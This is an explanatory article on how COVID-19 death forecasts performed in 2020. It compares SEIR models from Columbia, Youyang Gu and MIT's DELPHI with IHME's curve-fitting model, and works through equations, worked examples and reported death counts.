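# How COVID-19 forecasting models performed in 2020: SEIR models and the IHME curve-fitting model

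## The forecasts governments relied on in spring 2020

In the first three months of 2020, COVID-19 spread from China to most of the world. Governments had to decide whether to close schools and businesses, how many ventilators to buy and how long to keep people at home before anyone had good measurements of the virus. Many relied on mathematical models that forecast deaths. Two kinds mattered most in the United States. SEIR models, which epidemiologists have used in some form for about a century, simulate how an infection spreads through a population. In the last week of March, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington, began forecasting by fitting a bell-shaped curve to the deaths reported so far and using the rest of the curve to forecast deaths in the coming months. White House officials and the governor of New York consulted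 both kinds. Judging the forecasts takes some care, partly because policy and behaviour kept changing, and partly because IHME replaced its model with a very different one on 4 May.

### What people knew in March

The first reports, on 31 December 2019, described a pneumonia of unknown cause in the Chinese province of Hubei. Within two weeks, scientists had identified the virus, SARS-CoV-2, and published data on its genome. By the end of January, 18 countries had cases. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and by 17 March most European countries had announced national lockdowns. Findl and Suárez (2021) give this timeline in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, a philosophical study of the IHME model, and stress how little anyone then understood about why the virus spread so fast.

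On 16 March the White House published guidelines that asked Americans to keep their distance from one another for 15 days. Quartz pointed out that the guidelines were not mandatory, and states and cities chose whether to issue orders of their own. Those orders closed schools, bars, restaurants and other businesses that officials considered non-essential, and told people to stay at home. Some governments also restricted travel. Officials and modellers called these measures together "social distancing" or "mitigation".

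One of the two unknown quantities that governed how severe the epidemic could become was the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. A hundred infections lead to 200 more and then 400 at a reproduction number of 2, but to 80 and then 64 at 0.8. The number depends on the virus and on how often people meet, so closures can lower it and reopening can raise it. It also falls as people become immune, because the virus has fewer people left to infect.

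The infection fatality ratio is the share of all infected people who die, including those never tested. At the White House briefing on 29 March, the coronavirus response coordinator Deborah Birx said that models gave 1.6 to 2.2 million American deaths without mitigation, and that some of them had half the country infected (*Remarks by President Trump, Vice President Pence*). With half of roughly 330 million people infected, those totals would mean an infection fatality ratio of about 1% to 1.3%. No one in March 2020 could have confidently told those two values apart, though the difference between them amounts to 600,000 deaths.

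### Why forecasters counted deaths

Nobody could count infections, the obvious quantity to forecast, because case counts depend on who gets tested. South Korea tested widely, while American authorities, short of tests, largely kept them for people with severe disease. New York's governor reported in Rev's *Governor Andrew Cuomo New York Update Briefing Transcript April 2* (2020) that the state had tested 238,000 people and found 92,000 infections. With almost two in five tests positive, the state was almost certainly missing many milder cases. A rising case count might therefore mean more infections or only more testing.

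Limited testing distorted death counts less than case counts, because hospitals tested their sickest patients first. For this reason, IHME built its model on deaths, and reported deaths became the usual measure for comparing models.

Death counts have drawbacks too, and the first is delay. On 31 March, infectious disease scientist Anthony Fauci explained that new cases level off first, then hospital admissions, then intensive care, and finally deaths (White House, *Remarks by President Trump, Vice President Pence*, 2020). Ten days later, New York governor Andrew Cuomo announced that the number of patients in intensive care had fallen for the first time, and that another 777 people had died (Rev, *Andrew Cuomo New York COVID-19 Briefing Transcript April 10*, 2020). He said most of those who died had entered hospital about two weeks earlier. Death counts can therefore take weeks to show that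 a stay-at-home order is working or that a reopening is failing.

Reporting patterns add noise to daily death counts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected totals from the states, and offices report less at weekends. In the CDC series, the national death total rose by 469 on Sunday 2 August and by 1,340 the following Friday. On 15 April it rose by 6,489, compared with 2,330 the day before and 1,978 the day after, which is far too abrupt to be a change in how many people were dying. A model that treats each day's figure as accurate will fit this noise, so evaluators often smooth the series over a week or score cumulative totals.

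The official count of deaths was also too low. By the update of 31 December 2020, the CDC (2020) had received reports of 341,199 deaths. Death certificates for the year, which arrive more slowly, listed COVID-19 as an underlying or contributing cause of 377,883 deaths, about 11% more, according to the CDC's provisional mortality figures. Certificates also miss people whom no doctor suspected of having the disease. A curve fitted to reported deaths forecasts reported deaths, so it reproduces the undercount. A SEIR modeller who multiplies infections by an infection fatality ratio gets something closer to true deaths. Unless the modeller also calibrates the result to reports, the forecast can look too pessimistic against the official count even when the simulation is right.

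The horizon of a forecast is the time between its release and the date it is about. The CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* page, which gathered the work of many teams, covered the next four weeks, while IHME's first release covered four months. The delay between infection and death makes short and long forecasts quite different. Most people who will die in the next two weeks already have the virus, so a forecaster at that horizon is mostly estimating the outcomes of existing infections. Nearly all deaths four months ahead will come from infections that have yet to occur, so the forecaster has to guess what governors will order and whether people will comply.

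### The two kinds of model

A SEIR model sorts the population into four groups: susceptible people, exposed people who carry the virus but cannot yet pass it on, infectious people, and removed people, who have recovered or died. Equations calculate how many people move from one group to the next each day, using rates based on what researchers know about the disease. To represent a lockdown, the modeller reduces the rate of contact, and the size of that reduction can change the results considerably. In *Latest COVID-19 Projections Point to Spring Peak*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, a 30% reduction in social contact gave a national peak of roughly 20,000 new cases a day, with cases declining from the third week of April. A 20% reduction delayed the peak to as late as mid-May and raised it to about 30,000. Agent-based models are similar, but simulate millions of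 separate individuals as they work, travel and infect one another. Modellers can use both kinds to explore situations that have not arisen yet, such as a second wave after reopening, but the models need inputs that in March 2020 were mostly rough estimates.

IHME's first model worked differently. Its team looked at how daily deaths had risen and fallen in places the virus had struck earlier, at first Wuhan and then also 19 cities in Italy and Spain by mid-April, and fitted a curve of the same general shape to each American state. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, an article from the health news site STAT, explains that the model did not try to represent transmission, incubation or contact between people. It was therefore quick to run and needed little data beyond death counts and the dates of closures. However, it described only one wave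 and made a strong assumption about how quickly that wave would decline. The biologist Carl Bergstrom told Quartz that if a state took a month to climb to its peak, the model would bring it back down in about a month.

Findl and Suárez sort COVID-19 models into mechanistic ones, which simulate transmission, statistical ones, which fit a curve to data, and hybrids of the two. IHME's public model was a statistical curve fit from 25 March to 29 April 2020, and a hybrid that included a SEIR model from 4 May. An error rate attributed only to "IHME" could therefore belong to either of two very different models.

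### Who used them

The White House began using IHME's forecasts almost at once. President Trump had hoped to reopen the country by Easter, 12 April, but on 29 March he extended the distancing guidelines to 30 April. Birx said that her team had reviewed 12 models, including those from Imperial College London and Columbia University, and had then made its own estimate from reported cases. The team found afterwards that IHME's director, Christopher Murray, had independently reached the same numbers. Fauci confirmed at the same briefing that the projected toll had played a part in the decision. Earlier that day Birx had recommended IHME's website on television and said the model was "built as an infectious disease model", as quoted in IHME's *Our COVID-19 forecasting model, otherwise known as “the Chris Murray Model”* (2020). It was a curve-fitting model, not an infectious disease model in the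 usual sense, and her description suggests that the distinction mattered little to the people using the forecasts.

Two days later Birx explained more clearly how each model was used. Modellers from Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern and Imperial had estimated 1.5 to 2.2 million deaths without mitigation and 100,000 to 200,000 with it. IHME's model supplied details of timing, and Birx warned that it "assumes full mitigation". Axios' *White House projects 100,000 to 240,000 U.S. coronavirus deaths* (2020) reported the slightly wider range that reached the public. Anchorage Daily News' *America's most influential coronavirus model just revised its estimates downward* (2020) reported that the White House had relied on IHME in part for that range, though by Birx's account IHME's model was more of a cross-check.

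IHME's first release projected 81,114 deaths over four months, with a 95% interval from 38,242 to 162,106. The KQED article reports these figures but also describes IHME as "initially projecting up to 240,000" deaths, which was the top of the White House range, and then retreating to fewer than 70,000. The difference matters for how people later scored IHME, because its April revisions started from a much lower number than 240,000.

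By mid-April, officials in Washington were considering when to lift restrictions, and Quartz described IHME as apparently one of the administration's main sources on the question. Some epidemiologists were alarmed. In the KQED article, Ruth Etzioni of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center worried that officials would take a falling projection as proof that their response had averted a catastrophe, when the early projection had been shaky. She feared complacency about what it would take to stop the epidemic from flaring up again.

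States had a more practical reason to use the IHME model, since even its critics conceded that no other model offered estimates for every state. The Anchorage Daily News found that some states with few modellers of their own planned hospital capacity around it. IHME described its site as a hospital planning tool.

On 1 April Cuomo said, in remarks broadcast by CNN (2020), that New York was working with the consultancy McKinsey to study all the models and choose a moderate one for planning. The next day he described the range of forecasts as unhelpful. They put the peak 7 to 30 days away, mainly because modellers disagreed about how well distancing would work, and they projected that the state would need between 70,000 and 110,000 hospital beds when it had 53,000. Of the models he followed, only IHME's projected deaths, with about 93,000 nationally and 16,000 in New York. IHME's New York figure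 had been 10,243 on 27 March, so it had grown by more than half in under a week.

Cuomo ordered every hospital to add 50% to its capacity. On 10 April he compared the bed forecasts with what had happened:

| Source | Hospital beds needed |
|---|---|
| Columbia | 136,000 (New York City) |
| McKinsey, higher scenario | 110,000 |
| IHME | 73,000 |
| McKinsey, moderate scenario | 55,000 (statewide) |

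The actual curve was far below all the predictions. They did not all cover the same area, so ranking them means little. Cuomo said the modellers had to guess what policies the state would adopt and whether people would obey them, and that New Yorkers had complied better than the modellers guessed. That may well account for much of Columbia's error. It explains IHME's error less well, because IHME's model already assumed full mitigation. Jeffrey Shaman, who led Columbia's work, would not have called his numbers wrong. He told Newsday that they "aren't forecasts, they're projections", meaning statements about what would happen under given conditions.

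### The count to measure them against

These are the CDC's totals of reported deaths in the United States.

| Date in 2020 | Total reported deaths |
|---|---|
| 31 March | 3,602 |
| 30 April | 62,406 |
| 31 May | 104,379 |
| 4 August | 156,311 |
| 31 December | 341,199 |

The table includes 4 August because IHME's April projections ran to that date. In the second week of April IHME expected about 60,000 deaths by then, and a week later 68,000. The count passed the first figure on 29 April and the second on 4 May. On 12 May it passed the 81,114 deaths forecast in the original release, more than two months before that forecast ended. The interval around the 68,000 forecast contained the August count, but only because its upper end was 175,965, more than double the central estimate. IHME's intervals performed poorly at short range. Sally Cripps, a statistician whose team at the University of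 Sydney checked them, said in the KQED article that the actual number of next-day deaths had fallen outside the 95% interval 70% of the time. Reported deaths took longer to exceed the White House range than IHME's central estimates, passing its lower end on 27 May and its upper end on 11 November.

IHME's researchers used death counts from Johns Hopkins University rather than the CDC, as did many later evaluators, so totals for a given day can differ slightly between studies.

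## How a SEIR model produces a death forecast

To forecast deaths with a SEIR model, the modeller simulates infections day by day, then counts a small share of them as deaths some weeks later. The modeller also has to supply the simulation with a figure for future contact between people.

### The equations

The model tracks the fractions of the population that are susceptible (S), exposed (E), infectious (I) and removed. Modellers usually use R for both the removed group and the reproduction number, but here it means only the reproduction number. The lecture notes *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* (Ma, 2020) give the equations in their standard form.

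| Equation | What happens each day |
|---|---|
| dS/dt = −βSI | Susceptible people catch the virus |
| dE/dt = βSI − σE | The newly infected join the exposed group, and some exposed people become infectious |
| dI/dt = σE − γI | Those people join the infectious group, and some infectious people recover or die |
| dRemoved/dt = γI | People who have recovered or died join the removed group |

The expression dS/dt is the rate at which S changes. The transmission rate β (beta) is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Multiplying β by I accounts for all infectious people, and multiplying by S excludes their contacts with people who have already caught the virus. The rate σ (sigma) is 1 divided by the average latent period, the time between catching the virus and being able to pass it on. The rate γ (gamma) is 1 divided by the average infectious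 period. People who leave one group enter the next, so the four fractions always add up to 1.

Suppose the latent period is 3 days, the infectious period is 5 days and β is 0.5. A large city where almost everyone is susceptible has 900 exposed and 1,000 infectious people. Over the next day, the infectious people infect 500 others, a third of the exposed (300) become infectious, and a fifth of the infectious (200) recover or die. The city now has 1,100 exposed and 1,100 infectious people, and the computer repeats the calculation for the following day.

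The reproduction number at the start is β/γ, or infections per day times days spent infectious. In the example it is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Later it is β/γ multiplied by S, the share of people still susceptible, so it falls to 1 when S reaches 40%. If nobody changes their behaviour, infections keep growing until 60% of the population has caught the virus. In the United States that would be about 200 million people, and about 2 million deaths at an infection fatality ratio of 1%. This is why estimates of deaths without mitigation, such as those Birx quoted in March, were so high.

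The equations simplify by treating any two people as equally likely to meet. They also assume that a constant share of each group leaves it each day, so some people stop being infectious almost at once while a few remain infectious for weeks. Ma points out that real latent and infectious periods probably do not follow this pattern.

### From infections to deaths

To forecast deaths, the modeller multiplies each day's new infections by the infection fatality ratio and spreads the resulting deaths over later days, according to how long people take to die after infection. At a ratio of 1%, a thousand infections on one day lead to ten deaths, most of them two to four weeks later.

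Shaman's group at Columbia calculated each county's fatality ratio by averaging the ratios for different age groups, weighted by the ages of the county's residents. The group set the average time from becoming contagious to dying at 16 days. This was the sum of the best-fitting estimate of the time from becoming contagious to case confirmation, 9 days, and the 7 days by which the national death curve trailed the case curve.

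Youyang Gu, an independent data scientist who began publishing forecasts in April 2020, started with a ratio of reported deaths to infections of 1% for the United States. From June, he lowered each region's ratio over three months to 30% of its initial value, because treatment was improving and the people catching the virus were younger. Because the ratio used reported deaths, it already allowed for some of the undercount, and he believed the true ratio was higher.

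The simplest way to add deaths to a SEIR model is to have infectious people recover at one rate and die at another. The share who die then depends on both rates, so a modeller who assumes slower recovery also raises mortality without meaning to. An MIT group noticed this problem and avoided it in its model, DELPHI. As soon as people leave the infectious group, DELPHI separates those who will die from those who will recover.

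### Six weeks at three reproduction numbers

Early in an epidemic S is close to 1, and the exposed and infectious groups soon grow at the same steady rate, r. The second and third equations then become rE = βI − σE and rI = σE − γI. Eliminating E and I leaves (r + σ)(r + γ) = σβ, and dividing both sides by σγ gives (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ) = β/γ. With a 3-day latent and a 5-day infectious period, this is

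(1 + 3r)(1 + 5r) = R

*Transmissibility of COVID-19 in 11 major cities in China* uses the same formula to calculate the reproduction number R from the growth rate r of confirmed cases. A forecaster instead chooses R and solves for r.

The table follows three epidemics that each start with 1,000 new infections a day and are already growing or shrinking at a steady rate. It assumes 1% of infected people die, all of them 19 days after infection (3 latent days plus Columbia's 16).

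| R | r per day | Infections double or halve in | New infections after 42 days | Deaths on day 19 | Deaths on day 42 | Deaths on day 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.147 | 4.7 days (double) | 480 times as many | 10 | 290 | 4,800 |
| 1.25 | 0.030 | 23 days (double) | 3.5 times as many | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| 0.8 | −0.026 | 26 days (halve) | a third as many | 10 | 5 | 3 |

If the reproduction number is 2.5 at normal levels of contact, halving contacts lowers it to 1.25 and cutting them by 68% lowers it to 0.8. A forecaster who expects a 50% cut will project about ten times as many daily infections six weeks later as one who expects 68%. An error in the fatality ratio distorts the forecast less, because it multiplies every day's deaths by the same factor, while an error in contacts compounds with each round of infection. The difference takes time to appear in deaths, and on day 19 the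 three epidemics still have identical death counts.

Growth also depends on how the latent and infectious periods are distributed. Ma gives a formula that works for any distribution of the time between one infection and the next. In the example, that time averages 8 days but varies widely, and the quick transmissions speed up growth. If every transmission came after exactly 8 days, infections would grow about 120-fold in 42 days at an R of 2.5, instead of 480-fold.

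### How policy enters

The four equations have no term for school closures or stay-at-home orders, so modellers have to represent these policies as changes in β. They can assume the size of a change, estimate it from past cases and deaths, or infer it from phone data on how much people are moving around.

Phone data are useful to forecasters because they show within days whether people are staying at home, while deaths trail infections by weeks. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a comparison by members of IHME's own team, describes an Imperial College London model whose reproduction number depended on Google's mobility data. The University of Texas COVID-19 Modeling Consortium used location traces from the company SafeGraph, according to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19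 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024).

Phones record movement, but transmission also depends on masks, ventilation and how close people stand. Mobility data improved modellers' picture of the present, but the data stopped on the day they were downloaded, so modellers still had to guess what people would do next. Imperial's baseline held mobility at its current level. The University of Georgia's *COVID-19 forecasts for the US by State* gave three scenarios for each state, in which movement fell to 30% of normal (the level at which transmission had declined in New York City), stayed at its latest level, or returned to 100%.

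The Columbia, Gu and DELPHI models all estimated past transmission from reported cases or deaths. They differed more in how they handled the future:

| Model | Transmission up to the release date | Transmission afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Estimated county by county from cases and deaths | Set by the scenario |
| Youyang Gu | Reproduction numbers before and during lockdown, chosen by search to match deaths | A further reproduction number from the reopening date |
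| DELPHI (2020 version) | A curve fitted to each state's cases and deaths | The same curve, extended |

### Columbia: contact scenarios

The Columbia model is a SEIR model that divides the population into almost 60,000 groups by county of residence and county of work. Pei and Shaman (2020) describe it in *Initial Simulation of SARS-CoV2 Spread and Intervention Effects in the Continental US*. People mix in their work county for 8 hours a day and in their home county for the other 16, and some travel at random between counties. The model also separates reported infections from unreported ones, which may be less contagious.

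For this first version, Pei and Shaman used county case counts from 21 February to 13 March to estimate the parameters, then projected the epidemic for 180 days. They ran the model with no intervention, with contacts cut by 25%, with contacts cut by 50%, and with travel between counties cut by 95%. Cutting contacts flattened the curve more than cutting travel did, because by the time travel falls, the virus is already spreading within most of the counties people would have visited.

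After 13 March the group estimated a separate transmission rate for each county and revised it daily using a Kalman filter. The filter runs many copies of the simulation with different parameter values, compares the results with each day's reports, and shifts the values towards those that match best.

The group published future scenarios with 80%, 70% and 60% of normal contacts, and the peaks in Columbia's spring announcement came from scenarios of this kind. According to the group's description in May, contacts were cut by 20%, 30% or 40% every week in any county with at least ten reported cases that week, until the county's weekly cases began to fall. If the reproduction number starts at 2.5, five weekly cuts of 20%, three of 30% or two of 40% bring it below 1. The scenarios therefore assumed a much stronger response than their names suggest. A single, permanent cut to 60% of normal contacts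 would leave the reproduction number at 1.5, and infections would still grow about elevenfold in six weeks.

When states began to reopen in May, the group assumed that contacts in those states would rise by 10%, either once or every week, while contacts in states that kept their restrictions would continue to fall by 20% a week. It estimated that many counties in the reopening states had reproduction numbers near or above 1, where even a 10% rise in contacts could turn a decline into growth. It projected a national rebound two to four weeks after the first reopenings. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Projections Suggest Potential Late May COVID-19 Rebound*, Shaman warned that delays in confirming cases would hide the rebound until it was well under way.

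In a later set of projections, the group assumed that the country could bring back controls strong enough to cut transmission by 25% a week. The researchers conceded in the Mailman School's *COVID-19 Projections* that this might be too optimistic because the public was tired of distancing. To get a single forecast from Columbia's projections, a reader had to choose a scenario.

### Youyang Gu: three reproduction numbers

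Gu's model used far less data than Columbia's. Besides population figures, its only input was daily reported deaths from Johns Hopkins University. In *COVID-19 Death Forecasting*, he explains that each region has one reproduction number before people began distancing, another during lockdown and another after reopening. An S-shaped curve joins the first two, a shape Gu chose after looking at subway ridership in New York City and data from California. The computer finds how early and how steeply the curve drops. The fitted drop was steeper in New York than in Sweden, as one would expect.

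Gu took quantities such as the latent and infectious periods from published studies, most of them about Wuhan. He estimated the rest with a grid search, which runs a simulation for every combination of candidate values. Ten reproduction numbers and ten fatality ratios, for example, make 100 simulations. Each simulation's score is the average squared gap between simulated and reported daily deaths. If a simulation gives 10, 9 and 8 deaths on days when 15, 5 and 10 were reported, the squared gaps are 25, 16 and 4, and the score is 15. Gu discarded the worst 85% to 95% of combinations and built his forecast and its interval from the rest, giving more weight to those with lower scores.

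Gu could estimate the reproduction numbers before and during lockdown from death counts, but deaths don't reflect the reproduction number after reopening until weeks later. Until then he gave all the candidate values equal weight, which widened the forecast interval. He also had to assume when each state would reopen. He used the dates that the New York Times had collected, and 1 June for states that had not announced one. He expected the reproduction number to rise by up to 30% on reopening, from 0.6–1.0 under heavy distancing to 0.8–1.2. He based this on regions that had never locked down, including Sweden and South Dakota.

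### DELPHI: a curve of government response

DELPHI stands for Differential Equations Lead to Predictions of Hospitalizations and Infections. Bertsimas, Boussioux and colleagues (2020), in *From predictions to prescriptions*, expanded the four SEIR groups to 11 so that they could follow undetected, quarantined and hospitalised people separately. They multiplied the baseline transmission rate by a response curve, g(t), that changes over time:

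g(t) = 1 + (2/π) arctan(−(t − t₀)/k)

The arctan function gives a smooth curve that stays close to 2 until shortly before the date t₀, is exactly 1 on t₀, and then levels off towards 0. The parameter k sets how quickly it falls. If k is 5 days, g is about 1.7 ten days before t₀ and 0.3 ten days after it, a drop in transmission of more than 80%. The group interpreted the curve as describing a society that first carries on as normal, then changes its behaviour sharply, and finally can do little more to reduce transmission.

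DELPHI had 13 parameters. The researchers fixed six from clinical studies and fitted the other seven for each state, starting once the state had recorded more than 100 cases. They chose values for these seven that best matched reported cases and deaths, giving recent days more weight.

This curve can only go down, so extending a fit from a state in lockdown into the summer meant assuming that transmission would keep falling regardless of state policy. Bertsimas and colleagues handled reopening separately. They estimated how far g had typically fallen under each of seven combinations of policies, then raised it by the corresponding amount when a state lifted its restrictions. In one such run, lifting all of New York's restrictions on 12 May added as much as 25% to the state's total cases by September, and waiting another two weeks made the resurgence much smaller.

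Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues later changed the curve itself. In *Where to locate COVID-19 mass vaccination facilities?* (2021), they added a hump, with its own height, date and width, to represent a resurgence after restrictions had eased. They also let the mortality rate decline over time. The new version had 16 parameters, nine of them fitted. It could describe a second wave, but the hump's size and timing still had to be estimated from data that became available only once that wave had begun.

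### Why early data cannot pin down the parameters

In March 2020 forecasters could estimate little from the data except the growth rate, which does not determine a reproduction number. Ma's formula gives one only if the latent and infectious periods are known from other sources. The Columbia group began with a plausible range of 2 to 6 days for each. If infections grow at 0.147 a day, as in the fastest epidemic in the table, R is 1.7 when both periods last 2 days and 3.5 when both last 6 days. The two versions produce the same curve during the growth phase, so data from that phase cannot distinguish them.

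The forecasts diverge when contacts change. If contacts halve, R falls to 0.84 with 2-day periods, and over 42 days infections shrink to a sixth. With 6-day periods, R is still 1.8, and infections multiply tenfold over the same time. Two modellers could therefore agree on every past data point and on how much a lockdown would reduce contacts, and their forecasts would still differ by a factor of 60.

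Even the growth rate is hard to measure. Ma simulated an epidemic with a known growth rate in a population of 10,000 and fitted exponential curves to longer and longer stretches of it. Short stretches contained few cases, so chance had a large effect on the estimates. Longer ones gave estimates that were too low, because growth slows as people become immune. He concluded that no reliable method exists for choosing the stretch to fit. Forecasters in spring 2020 also had to deal with a changing supply of tests and a population that was starting to stay at home.

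Death counts also don't determine the number of infections, since ten deaths a day could come from 1,000 daily infections at a fatality ratio of 1% or from 2,000 at 0.5%. The choice of ratio hardly affects the death forecast over a few weeks, and Gu found that his forecasts were not sensitive to it. It matters over many months, because at 0.5% twice as many people have become immune for the same number of deaths. The DELPHI researchers had the same problem with cases. Very different assumptions about the share of infections that testing detected fitted the data equally well but led to very different predictions, so the researchers fixed the share at 20% based on outside reports.

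Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. *On Parameter Identifiability in Network-Based Epidemic Models* distinguishes structural unidentifiability, where different parameter values give exactly the same observations, from practical unidentifiability, where the observations differ too little to separate in noisy data. It also cites earlier work in which the uncertainty around the reproduction number grew as modellers added parameters. A model with 11 groups can be more realistic than one with four but harder to estimate. Before the pandemic, *Assessing parameter identifiability in compartmental dynamic models using a computational approach* warned that modellers often don't check identifiability. *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (Gallo, Frasca and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for tracing how errors in the data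 affect estimates of the parameters and of unobserved quantities, such as the number of infected people without symptoms.

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, studied the simpler model without an exposed group. They found that the reproduction number and the final size of an outbreak are often hard to estimate from data, while the height and date of the peak and the initial growth rate are easier to estimate. This is encouraging for hospital planners, but the result assumes a constant transmission rate. In spring 2020, the date of the peak depended largely on when people stopped meeting.

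To reduce this problem, all three groups took some parameters from clinical studies. Gu varied only a few parameters at a time, noting that 20 days of data could hardly determine five unknowns. He tested his settings by fitting the first 20 days of a region's deaths and forecasting the next ten. He and the Columbia group also ran their forecasts with many parameter sets, so their intervals reflected some of the uncertainty in the parameters.

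None of this helped estimate present or future transmission. Because deaths lag infections, Gu's estimate of the current reproduction number came, as he acknowledged, more from his assumptions than from data. His range for the period after reopening, 0.8 to 1.2, leads to very different forecasts. With the 3-day and 5-day periods of the worked example, infections after 42 days would be a third of their starting level at 0.8 and 2.7 times that level at 1.2.

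## How IHME's first model fitted a curve to deaths

IHME's first model represented daily deaths in each American state as a bell curve. The researchers used closure dates and the experience of Wuhan to estimate when each curve would peak. The model did not include a transmission rate, latent period or infection fatality ratio.

### Why IHME avoided SEIR models

IHME built the model at the request of UW Medicine, the University of Washington's hospital system, which needed to know when demand for beds and ventilators would peak and how high it would go. IHME's researchers argued that SEIR models were badly suited to that question.

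The IHME team's main evidence came from Wuhan. The SEIR models they had read suggested that 25% to 70% of a population would eventually catch the virus, which would mean millions of American deaths. But Wuhan imposed strict distancing on 23 January, and by 15 March it was recording at most one new infection a day, with fewer than 0.5% of residents confirmed as infected. Findl and Suárez quote Murray as saying that transmission models "show exponential growth up to the point where everybody gets infected", and that Imperial College and others assumed people would not change their behaviour.

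That is a good objection only to SEIR models run at a constant contact rate. Modellers can lower the rate, and both Imperial and Columbia had done so by the end of March.

IHME had a stronger argument about the models' inputs. According to Findl and Suárez, its researchers distrusted early transmission models because modelers had to borrow assumptions from other viruses. A curve fitted to deaths doesn't need those assumptions, because it reflects both how fast the virus spreads and how often it kills, without separate estimates of each. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), which IHME's team posted in April, adds that few SEIR planning models had forecast a peak followed by a decline.

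Aravkin, a member of the IHME team who later described the method in a forecasting journal, also gives a statistical reason for using a curve with few parameters. Such a curve can pick out the trend in noisy counts, and its rigid shape keeps forecasts stable months ahead. But that rigidity also meant that a forecast for July depended heavily on deaths following a bell curve.

### The curve

The researchers fitted cumulative deaths per person, which climb in an S shape while daily deaths trace a bell. *Appendix B* (2020), the technical supplement to the April paper, gives the formula:

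D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The level p is the cumulative death rate the location eventually reaches. The peak date β is the day with the most deaths, and the growth parameter α sets how steeply deaths climb and fall. Time t starts when a location's cumulative death rate passes 0.31 per million. The researchers chose that threshold because death rates in different places grew most similarly after that point.

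The slope of this curve gives daily deaths:

D′(t) = (pα/√π) × exp(−α²(t − β)²)

Suppose a place will lose 60,000 people in all and α is 0.07.

| Days from the peak | Deaths that day | Total deaths so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20 before | 330 | 1,400 |
| 10 before | 1,450 | 9,700 |
| 0 | 2,370 | 30,000 |
| 10 after | 1,450 | 50,300 |
| 20 after | 330 | 58,600 |
| 30 after | 29 | 59,900 |

The bell curve is symmetric, so exactly half of all deaths come before the peak. If 30,000 people have died by the peak, the total must be 60,000, whatever the values of α and β. IHME fitted each state separately and added the results, so its national curve was flatter than a single bell, but the doubling rule still applied to each state.

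After its peak, a bell curve also falls by a larger percentage each day, whereas an epidemic with a steady reproduction number below 1 shrinks by the same percentage every day. In the example, deaths are falling at a rate of about 0.1 a day ten days after the peak and about 0.2 a day ten days later. With the 3-day latent and 5-day infectious periods of the SEIR example, a rate of 0.1 requires a reproduction number of 0.35. A rate of 0.2 requires a reproduction number of zero, meaning that nobody infects anyone. Beyond that point, deaths on the curve fall faster than they could in a SEIR model with those periods.

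IHME's researchers also tried a logistic curve, another symmetric S shape. It has a longer tail than the error function because its daily deaths eventually fall by a nearly constant percentage each day. They rejected it because the error function fitted the available data better, though in March those data included only one epidemic that had run its course.

### Why the peak date had to come from elsewhere

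A state's early deaths are weak evidence of when its deaths will peak. If a state has 10 deaths on the first day and daily deaths are growing by about a fifth each day, a bell curve with an α of 0.07 that peaks on day 20 fits and leads to 1,800 deaths in total. A bell curve with an α of 0.05 that peaks on day 39 also fits but leads to 16,500. After a week, the first curve gives 31 deaths a day and the second gives 35, and weekend reporting alone could hide that difference. SEIR modellers had the same trouble with their own parameters.

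IHME used data from places where the epidemic was further along. The researchers first adjusted for age, since the virus killed far more old people than young ones. If typical death rates by age implied 3 deaths per 1,000 people in an Italian region and 2 per 1,000 in an American state, they multiplied the Italian figures by two-thirds before using them for that state.

They then linked the locations in what statisticians call a mixed-effects model, in which each parameter has a shared average and a local adjustment:

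| Parameter | How the model set it for each location |
|---|---|
| α (growth) | exp(average + local adjustment) |
| β (peak date) | (average multiplier + local adjustment) × covariate |
| p (level) | exp(average + local adjustment) |

The exponential keeps α and p positive. The covariate, a number the researchers calculated for each location before fitting, measured how late that location had closed down. It was the model's only information about policy.

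### Turning closures into a number

For the first release, the researchers tracked four measures: school closures, closures of non-essential businesses, stay-at-home orders and severe travel restrictions. They counted the days between a location passing the death threshold and adopting these measures. A day with one measure in force counted as 0.67 of a day, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero. They combined the result with the time Wuhan had taken to peak after closing down, and scaled the values so that Wuhan's was 1.

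Suppose a state spends 5 days past the threshold with no measures, 6 days with one and 4 days with two, then adopts a third. Its weighted count is 5 + 4.0 + 1.3, or about 10.4 days. *Appendix B* gives 21 days for the time from closure to peak, which brings the total to 31.4. Wuhan had all four measures within 6 days of the threshold, so its total is at most 27. The state's covariate is then about 1.16, and the model predicts that its peak will come 16% later than Wuhan's, counting from the threshold.

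No US state had severe travel restrictions until Alaska imposed them on 28 March, according to an IHME update reprinted in Manchester Ink Link's *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*. But the weights brought the count to zero at the third measure, so a state with the other three measures scored as if it had closed as completely as Wuhan. IHME's researchers called these equivalences arbitrary and admitted that matching Wuhan might take all four measures.

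The covariate also recorded only when officials had issued orders, not how strict the orders were or whether people obeyed them. In Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020), Abraham Flaxman of IHME said, "We are assuming it will happen here in much the same way." Edward Kaplan, who models epidemics at Yale, replied that this assumption scared him because no American restrictions were as severe as Wuhan's.

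Many states had not yet adopted three measures, so the researchers had to guess what governors would do. Until mid-April they assumed that states would adopt the missing measures within a week, and from the 17 April release they allowed three weeks. They also assumed that every measure would then stay in place, so the forecast depended on a lockdown that no one had promised. IHME announced on 17 April that the model no longer assumed any future changes in mandates, but both the April paper and its appendix describe the three-week assumption.

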